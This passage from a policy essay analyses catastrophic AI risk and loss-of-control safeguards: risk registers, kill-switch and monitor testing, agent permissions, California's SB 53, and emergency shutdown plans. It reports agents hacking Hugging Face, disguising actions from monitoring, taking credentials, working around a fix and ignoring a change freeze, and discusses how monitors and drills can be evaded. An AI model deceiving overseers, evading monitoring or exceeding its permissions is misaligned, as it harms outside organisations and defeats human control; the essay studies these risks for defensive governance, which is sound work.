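The study's threshold explains part of this result. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage. These figures equate one death with $100,000, whereas SB 53's equate one victim with $20 million. A rise in unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The probabilities are also opinions about events with no track record. The experts disagreed about priorities too. When each chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists.

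Separate rules can also produce separate teams that do not share what they know. Tina Paikeday, who advises on responsible AI at the recruitment software company Findem, told TechTarget that keeping security and responsible AI in silos is "a liability". The Hugging Face attack supports her view, since OpenAI's staff had seen the early signs in May but the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about them. After the attack, Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* advised companies to govern agents through authorisation, logging, monitoring and incident response, which they already use against ordinary incidents. A company can set stricter conditions for its most dangerous systems and still use the same monitoring and incident response for all of them.

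### One scale and ordinary defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs a special approach to safety and argue that the main defences belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. Email filters, browser warnings and access limits work against fraudsters whether or not they use AI, and would also help against a misaligned system that tried to break in by itself.

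Some researchers call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out the impact after taking more measurements. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation would not reveal whether it will happen.

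A speculative risk can still be large. The asteroid comparison also has an important flaw, because astronomers could study YR4 without bringing it closer, while developers learn whether an AI system is dangerous largely by running it, which can itself create some of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to catch dangerous systems early. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The incidents of 2026 only partly support this view. The agents did misbehave before release, but the tests harmed outsiders, and OpenAI took eight days to notice an attack in progress. Staged testing is a good safeguard only if the early stages are properly isolated and someone is monitoring them.

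They answer the problem of incentives with historical examples. Competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants dangerous until regulation forced companies to pay for safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo deployed cautiously and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media has gone worse, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Car crashes are easy to trace and small enough for a company to compensate. An engineered pandemic might be neither, so these examples don't rebut Kolt's argument for the largest harms.

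The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) treats an intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The paper argues that such measures aren't always wrong but need a stronger justification. It favours resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Limiting access to powerful models relies on a single barrier, and the paper estimates that publicly available models are at most months behind the most advanced ones. If the barrier fails in a society that has built no other defences, the damage is greater.

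Security testing is their best precedent. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these programs, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. As a result, software became safer without restrictions on the tools.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage supports the case for resilience, since an airline with good manual procedures would have coped better whether the cause was a faulty software update, an AI agent or a burst pipe. Resilience helps less against harms that leave no opportunity to recover. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a pathogen before anyone makes it, but it has to work the first time.

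Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can do harm without waiting for slow organisational change, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also accept that restrictions on access may help in the short run, and that the US government has been slow to invest in resilience. Their argument is therefore strongest where defences already exist. Where they don't, a temporary limit on a dangerous model could give people time to build them, and the dispute is then about how long the limit should last and who may lift it.

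One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike its predecessors. This is a fair logical point, but the reply's author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, which suggests that people who disagree about the nature of AI can agree on measures such as protecting hospitals.

### Ordinary harms that add up

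Many ordinary harms might also add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, for example by turning the world's resources into paperclips. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

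The accumulative route to catastrophe requires a society to suffer damage faster than it repairs it. In a simple model, a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and shocks of 50 occur occasionally. AI-related harms such as fraud, distrust and unemployment reduce its capacity by 6 units a year, while repairs restore 2. After 12 years it can absorb 52 units and would still survive a shock. A year later its capacity is 48, and the same shock would make it collapse. If repairs restored 6 units a year, its capacity would stay at 100 and it would continue to survive these shocks.

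Kasirzadeh illustrates the route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and attackers can enter vital networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts become wars.

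The scenario is coherent, but its catastrophic outcome depends largely on the final shock. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be catastrophic even in a healthy society, so the example cannot show how much the earlier erosion contributed. A more convincing case would start with a shock that societies have already survived.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. But most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, so the pandemic also supports the objection. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible policy, but it does not make the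 hypothesis easier to test. The paper also leaves open how to set the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes critical.

Bales reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a superintelligence or an agent with insatiable goals. His model has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum, and the total may be catastrophic. For example, disinformation could make it harder for a government to manage a blackout, and the blackout could make people more willing to believe disinformation. He sets aside the ways in which AI might strengthen defences, because he asks only whether such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. The paper shows that it is, but does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

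Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this view. They think that inequality, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press deserve more attention than runaway AI. But they doubt that these harms would threaten human survival, and they blame the present course of capitalism for them more than cyberattackers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that need not involve any accident or attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, companies and states can prosper while neglecting human needs. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, the economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

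A bank that replaces its loan officers with a cheaper and more accurate AI system has had no incident, and neither have other banks that do the same. No single replacement would count as catastrophic, but together they could leave people with little bargaining power, even if every one succeeds. Any scheme that waits for an incident before acting therefore has a serious gap.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that institutions stop serving people once they no longer need their labour. Many states that depend on oil revenue are autocracies, which gives the claim some support. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, and pensioners keep their votes and incomes long after they stop working. Laws and ownership can protect people who have no economic leverage, though it is uncertain how long they would do so if almost nobody had any.

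### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics think that treating catastrophic AI risk as a separate category does harm because it draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk can ignore suffering in the global South.

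*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk may not have caused the enthusiasm for AI, since the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both. Enthusiasm and investment may not reduce attention to present harms either. The paper grants that some distraction is possible when people speak only of abstract future systems and play down current harm.

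The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five news items about existential risks, others saw five about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter.

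Headlines about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

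These results are strong evidence against the idea that individual readers can worry about only one thing. They are much less informative about institutions, because reading five headlines doesn't require anyone to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time, and an auditor who spends a week rehearsing a shutdown cannot spend that week checking a recruitment tool for bias.

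TechTarget argues that policymakers respond faster to security threats than to unfairness. It cites a US executive order on early government access to advanced models, issued after reports about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But hacking is a present danger too, so this is weak evidence that distant fears are crowding out current ones. The Dutch and Australian scandals show that present harms can go unaddressed for other reasons. Both schemes ran for years before ChatGPT appeared, when few ministers were talking about AI catastrophe. Their victims had little political power, and both governments wanted the money back.

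### What goes into the risk register

A risk register is a company's list of what could go wrong, with the likelihood and impact of each risk, the person responsible and the planned safeguards. Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

Suppose a company expects one small data leak a year, costing $200,000. It also runs an AI agent with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost society $50 billion. The company is worth $1 billion, so it cannot lose more than that.

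| Risk | Score | Company's average yearly loss | Society's average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data leak | 5 × 2 = 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Disaster | 1 × 5 = 5 | $100,000 | $5 million |

The leak ranks first by score and by the company's own losses, but the disaster is 25 times as important when measured by society's losses. The score understates the disaster because its top mark covers everything from a bad quarter to a national emergency, and the company's figure understates it because other people would bear 98 per cent of the damage.

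Supporters of separate rules would take the disaster out of the scoring. The company would have to show that the risk was below a fixed limit before it ran the agent, and could not use higher profits to justify a higher risk. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the company could keep the disaster in the same register if it counted harm to outsiders and extended the impact scale. It would spend more of its budget on backups, manual procedures and limits on what the agent can reach.

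If ordinary harms accumulate, the register also needs entries for trends, such as how many decisions staff could still make without the system. A company cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same model, so Kasirzadeh proposes that oversight bodies for different sectors share such information, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The disempowerment argument implies that the company should also record successful automation, at least where it leaves people unable to take the work back.

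Critics who fear that catastrophic risks distract from known harms would protect the money for those harms, so that a bias audit does not lose its funding whenever somebody proposes a more dramatic scenario. They could also reasonably ask for evidence that the feared disaster is possible with the systems the company runs.

Most of these changes are compatible if the register has separate columns for the type of failure and its worst plausible consequences. The grid operator and the clothing retailer would both enter "drift" in the first column. In the second, the grid operator would enter a national blackout and the retailer a surplus of coats. The grid operator would also need a tested way to run the grid without the model.

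## Safeguards against loss of oversight and how they are tested

A power grid operator can write in its risk register that its engineers can run the network without the AI model, but an auditor has to watch them do it to find out whether that is true. Gaps like this between what is documented and what has been tested are why the Cloud Security Alliance criticises existing safeguards as too abstract, static or narrow.

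A rule requiring a company to maintain appropriate human oversight is too abstract, because a policy document may be enough to satisfy it and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the company complies. If a company is certified in January and replaces its model in March, the certificate is still based on the old model. An audit of one company's agent is too narrow if the company's bank and suppliers run agents on the same model, because a flaw in that model would affect all of them.

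The complaint applies to the Alliance's own STAR for AI programme. According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), a company reaches Level 1 by assessing itself. Level 2 combines automated scoring by the Alliance with an outside auditor's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate does not show that anyone has tried to switch an agent off.

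*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate frontier models. It also finds that frontier developers' newer safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. The Alliance nevertheless plans to align its tests with ISO/IEC 42001. That would make the Catastrophic Risk Annex easier for companies to adopt, but it could also carry over some of the weaknesses the Alliance criticises.

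The Alliance's April announcement gives four examples of what the Annex would test but sets no pass marks. The evidence would include logs from running systems, the results of red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and incident drills. Considering a particular system, such as an agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers, makes it easier to judge how much each test could establish.

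### Approval that an agent cannot bypass

Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes would have failed the Alliance's test of human approval because the agent could ignore it. The manufacturer could have its bank refuse any payment from the payments agent unless a named employee's approval is recorded in a system the agent cannot alter.

An auditor could ask testers to attempt payments without approval. The auditor would learn even more by checking that every payment in the bank's records for the past three months has a matching approval. Those records do not depend on the agent or on the company's own logs, and they cover ordinary working days as well as the day of the test.

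However, a clerk who approves every request in two seconds also leaves a perfect record. To measure the clerk's judgement, the auditor could mix known bad requests into the normal work, with a safeguard that prevents them from being paid. If the clerk rejects 30 out of 40, the clerk's review stops about three-quarters of bad requests of that kind. It may stop far fewer if the requests are subtler or the clerk no longer expects an audit.

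### Limits on risky actions

The Alliance also proposes testing whether "action gating" prevents unsafe escalation. A gate blocks certain actions, such as paying an account the company has never used, until a person or a separate system approves them. The auditor could ask for the list of gated actions, logs of blocked attempts, and a red team's report on its attempts to bypass the gate.

Good test results would show that the gate works for the actions on the list, but the list may be incomplete. Actions that are harmless individually can also do harm together. A gate on payments above $10,000 would let through 100 payments of $9,900, which add up to $990,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

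The results also go out of date when the company gives the agent a new tool or a more capable model. An auditor could compare the dates of those changes with the dates of the tests. If the model changed in June and the gate was last tested in February, that would be a clear failure, even if the gate passed that test.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The Alliance wants companies to show that kill switches and rollback functions, which restore an earlier state, work "under pressure", but it does not define the phrase. A demanding test would be an unannounced drill on a busy day, with the usual manager away. The auditor would measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, and check that every copy and scheduled job had also stopped.

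A written plan is much weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety non-profit, published OpenAI's statement that it had formal incident-response plans, including procedures for AI safety incidents, escalation thresholds and on-call staff. In July 2026, the leaders handling OpenAI's investigation still did not know about warning signs that an internal team had seen in May.

A single successful drill proves little about reliability. If a switch works with probability r each time, and the drills are independent, the chance that it works n times in a row is rⁿ. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence that the switch is better than r therefore needs enough successes in a row to make rⁿ less than 0.05:

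| Reliability to demonstrate | Successful drills needed in a row |
|---|---|
| Better than 90 per cent | 29 |
| Better than 93 per cent | 42 |
| Better than 99 per cent | 299 |

In the earlier deployment example, a company facing a possible loss of $1.5 billion needed a shutdown procedure that worked more than 93 per cent of the time. The procedure would have to pass 42 drills in a row to show this, and few companies would interrupt their business that often. They could test parts of the procedure separately. They could also run most drills on a copy of the system, but they would then have to show that the copy behaves like the original.

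The calculation also assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills. An agent that does not resist a drill might resist a real shutdown, particularly if it can tell the two apart. Rollback can restore the manufacturer's payment records in minutes, but it cannot recover money that has already gone out. The manufacturer's bank can only ask the receiving bank to return it.

### Detecting unexpected behaviour

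Detection is the hardest of the four to test, because auditors can only test for behaviour that somebody has thought of. The Alliance refers to "emergent behavior", roughly behaviour that nobody designed or predicted. A monitor that catches all 50 of a red team's scenarios may still miss behaviour that the team didn't think of.

Detection rates can also mislead. Suppose the payments agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Over ten days, the monitor will probably catch the one harmful action and raise about 100 false alarms. A company that reports only the 99 per cent omits that about one alert in 100 is real. Staff may soon stop acting on the alerts, as Knight Capital's staff did not act on their 97 emails.

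An auditor should therefore ask how many alerts staff received, how many they investigated, and how long they took to find the real problems. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching past test runs, and a company could similarly test its monitor by searching its own records for problems the monitor missed. Such a search probably provides the best available evidence about unexpected behaviour because the cases come from the system's actual use, but it can find only what the company recorded.

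### Three questions about the payments agent

All four tests examine safeguards after a company has decided what an agent may do. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research start earlier, with the agent's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose these because a company can decide today what its agent has access to, while researchers still know too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

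The deployment context is the task and the setting. Stix and colleagues ask whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military work or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. A manufacturer's payments department would normally be a low-stakes setting, but the stakes would be higher if the manufacturer were the only supplier of a medicine and many wrong payments left it unable to pay for ingredients.

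Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which an agent can affect the world, such as an email account. Permissions are what the agent has authority to do with them. The company should remove any affordance the task does not need, consider what harm each remaining one could do, and grant the fewest permissions that still let the agent work. For the payments agent, the review might look like this:

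| Affordance or permission | Does the task need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Yes | Keep |
| Prepare payments to accounts already on file | Yes | Keep |
| Release payments | Only small, routine ones | Keep, with limits per payment and per day |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Remove; a clerk makes the change after phoning the supplier |
| Send email | Sometimes | Allow drafts, which a clerk sends |
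| Browse the web or run programs | No | Remove |
| Change its own limits or logs | No | Remove |

Stix and colleagues worry that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. Limits on email also address this concern. The manufacturer could allow only people outside the payments department to grant the agent new permissions.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to decide which permissions to restrict first. An organisation gives the model test questions that resemble its real work, studies the wrong answers, and removes the permissions that those answers would require and the right answer would not. The paper's example is an assistant that handles classified notes in which some lines have no secrecy marking. The right answer is to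 propose a marking, leave those lines out of the summary, and refer them to a person. The assistant can do all of this without permission to edit the notes or summarise unmarked lines, so the agency can withdraw both permissions.

A test question for the payments agent might describe an invoice from a known supplier that gives a new bank account. The right answer is to hold the payment and alert a clerk. A wrong answer is to update the supplier's record and pay, which, unlike the right answer, requires permission to change bank details. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be biased or unrealistic and can miss important cases, and that models may recognise they are being tested. Their paper illustrates the method with one invented question, so it does not show how much harm the method would prevent.

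If human approval is the only limit on what the agent can do, a person has to review every action, which can take a lot of staff time. For example, if the manufacturer receives 1,000 payment requests a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full working day without a break. Thirty seconds is also hardly enough to compare an invoice with an order. At two minutes each, the company would need five clerks.

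Permissions and limits keep the amount of human review manageable. Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 payment requests a day, and 40 of them need approval because they involve a new account, a large sum or a mismatch with the order. At five minutes each, a clerk could review them in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The agent would pay the other 960 without approval, so the company also needs to limit the possible losses. If the bank blocks automatic payments above a total of $400,000 a day and the company checks its accounts every three days, an agent that misdirected every payment could lose at most $1.2 million before the check.

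The limit works whether the cause is misalignment, a malfunction or a forged invoice. But it caps only each company's loss, so 1,000 companies using the same agent with the same flaw could lose $1.2 billion in total. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to lead companies to give AI systems broader permissions and riskier work. The company should therefore repeat the review whenever somebody asks to raise a limit.

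### What California requires developers to report

An incident that involves more than one company is hard for any one of them to understand. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and OpenAI, which had the records, took days to connect them to the break-in. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, argue that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

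California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text in AGORA recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
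- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such deception do not count.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. This weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to disable a hospital's equipment, the event does not qualify as the third kind until a patient is hurt. Before then, only the model's deception of the developer could trigger the rule. A responsible company would surely call the hospital anyway, but SB 53 would not clearly require it to.

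Legislators' final changes to the bill narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Developers therefore do not have to report every alarming test result, but the state may not hear about near misses, which can warn of problems before they cause harm.

None of the four main cases of 2026 clearly meets the definition:

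| Case | Known deaths or injuries | Harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk | Deception of the developer | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | None | No | Yes, in some records | Arguable |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | None | No | None reported | No |
| AISI's test runs | None | No | None reported; agents deceived outsiders | No |
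| Medicare portal | None | No | None reported | No |

The Hugging Face case is the closest. Agents disguised some of their actions in a test designed to measure hacking ability rather than to elicit deception. But the disguises were small, and it is debatable whether they were aimed at OpenAI's monitoring and whether they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its evidence of disguised actions later that month, so his statement may not settle whether the hack was reportable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's earlier veto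 of a broader bill.

A reporting duty would have done little to make the Hugging Face case public sooner, since OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection. It could have mattered more in the Medicare case. OpenAI had noted that breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. But reports under SB 53 go to California, so an Australian agency would have learned of the breach only if California or OpenAI had told it.

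OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement fits the Hugging Face and Medicare cases well and would apply even if no one were injured. The quoted passage requires monitoring, but a legislature would still have to decide who should be told the results.

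### Internal use and the problem of verification

SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their published safety frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight.

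These summaries could be valuable, because all four of the 2026 cases occurred before release or in testing. But they can cover only what the company has assessed. OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand the agents' messages in June 2026, so an accurate summary that month might have left them out. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state must publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but if officials keep to Snow's reading, the first edition could omit all four cases.

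Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project claimed that OpenAI broke this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputes the claim, Fortune (2026) reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group opposes using SB 53 as a national model, but the Midas dispute supports its objection because outsiders could not easily check who was right.

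A company can also rewrite its framework. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the law does not set a minimum level of safety. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law, much older and more general grounds than SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI says the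 suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Nobody outside the case can yet tell how serious the 80 incidents were or which definition of lost control was used to count them. But if the figure is even roughly right, California learned more from an investigation than from its reporting system. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

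### The EU's Code and Illinois's audits

Stix and colleagues note that a company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control. It must decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and should not go ahead if the risk is not. With some exceptions, it must also bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act.

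Under the Code, a company has two days to report after learning that its model may have seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights to outside computers, even if nobody is injured. The Hugging Face attack fits this category better than any of California's, although it is less clear how the duty applies to a model that was not yet on the European market.

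Illinois has addressed verification more directly. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's Senate Bill 315 as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. The audits begin in 2028. An outside auditor could compare a developer's framework with its logs, and might have found that OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs in May. But an annual audit would probably not have prevented an attack that began in July.

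Auditors also need something specific to test. If a framework specifies only "appropriate" monitoring, an auditor can confirm little more than the existence of some monitoring. The tests in the Alliance's Annex could fill this gap if they are specific enough and ready in time. The Alliance plans to finish the Annex in December 2027, just before the Illinois audits start. As in financial auditing, an auditor that the client can replace has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, so a regulator should look at who chooses and pays the auditor as well as at the report.

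### Warning levels

Governments also need to know when a pattern of incidents calls for action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They track seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and combine the evidence into five warning levels above normal operation:

| Level | Evidence |
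|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; large-scale harm |

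The Hugging Face attack is hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But the agents disguised their actions, took credentials without permission and coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, which are at least three indicators in one case. They also did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. Whether the attack counts as Level 4 depends on whether all the signs listed at that level must be present or one is enough.

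The scale mixes where an incident happened with how serious it was. This works if dangerous behaviour appears first in the laboratory and only later in real use, but in 2026 test systems attacked real organisations. Separate ratings for setting and seriousness would handle such cases better. Each level would also be more useful if it triggered a particular action, such as a call to a government agency or a halt to certain tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave detailed measures to later publications.

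### Emergency plans for accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher divides the management of a loss-of-control incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. These stages resemble the ordinary cycle for cybersecurity incidents, with verification added to confirm that control has really been lost. He describes the plan by Somani and colleagues at RAND as emphasising readiness within organisations and coordination among the many parties involved. Other RAND researchers have set out what institutions and governments need in place before such planning can work.

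How each plan defines loss of control affects when people would use the plan. Somani and colleagues define it broadly, so people could start their plan while the system is still easy to stop. Gruetzemacher's stricter definition suits a later and rarer stage, which none of the 2026 cases reached.

Where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible, he separates accidents from adversarial incidents. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast, or people have become too dependent on them, but no system is trying to defeat its overseers. In an adversarial incident, a system intentionally undermines human control. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries, in three classes of severity:

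| Class | Extent of the response | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
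| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

A circuit breaker acts automatically at a preset threshold and is easy to reset. Stock exchanges use one to halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut the reactor down when it exceeds safe limits. These work because the danger usually ends once the process stops or slows down. An automatic limit on Knight Capital's account would have been a circuit breaker.

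A more senior official must authorise each escalation, and the measures stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because an adversarial system might otherwise wait for the restrictions to end and start again. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops the harm, from neutralisation, which removes its source. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows why this distinction matters, even though the stakes were much smaller. The company had fixed the software but not the agents' behaviour.

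The same case is hard to classify under this division. No agent seems to have pursued escape from human control as a goal in itself, and much of the harm came from agents passing work to one another, so the incident looks accidental. But the agents also worked around the repair, as an adversary would. Responders would have to choose a strategy before they knew which kind of incident they faced. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap, but his framework does not cover detection or verification. In doubtful cases, it seems sensible to use a quick circuit breaker first and to treat the incident as adversarial when deciding whether to reset the breaker.

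He also argues that the system should disconnect by default if a circuit breaker fails or someone tampers with it. This is right for the payments agent, since late payments are annoying but rarely dangerous, but an agent that balances a power grid should disconnect by default only if engineers or simpler equipment can take over immediately.

### The damage a shutdown can do

A shutdown may be worth ordering even if the danger is probably not real. Suppose it would certainly prevent a disaster costing D but would itself cost S. It is worth ordering when the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

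p × D > S

If a disaster would cost $50 billion and stopping one data centre costs $1 million, the authorities should stop the data centre whenever the probability of the disaster is above 0.002 per cent. If they would instead have to cut a country's networks at a cost of $1 billion, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Frequent false alarms are therefore more tolerable when the response is stopping a data centre than when it is cutting a country's networks. Gruetzemacher similarly considers automatic measures generally unsuitable for the most severe class of response, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

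At that level, the damage itself could be catastrophic. A widespread loss of power would stop life-support equipment and disrupt food, water and medical supplies, and Gruetzemacher thinks billions of people could be affected. He would reserve such measures for an imminent threat to human control of the world, and would require extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. Strong evidence may be hard to get quickly, so a government might have to decide without it. The government might also be unable to carry out the measures it ordered. Gruetzemacher cites a RAND analysis by Michael Vermeer that describes a complete shutdown of the global internet as particularly difficult.

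Restarting systems can take much longer than stopping them. Repairs after the CrowdStrike outage took days, although the company had quickly withdrawn the faulty update and nobody had to worry that the cause would return. After an adversarial incident, technicians would have to check each system before reconnecting it.

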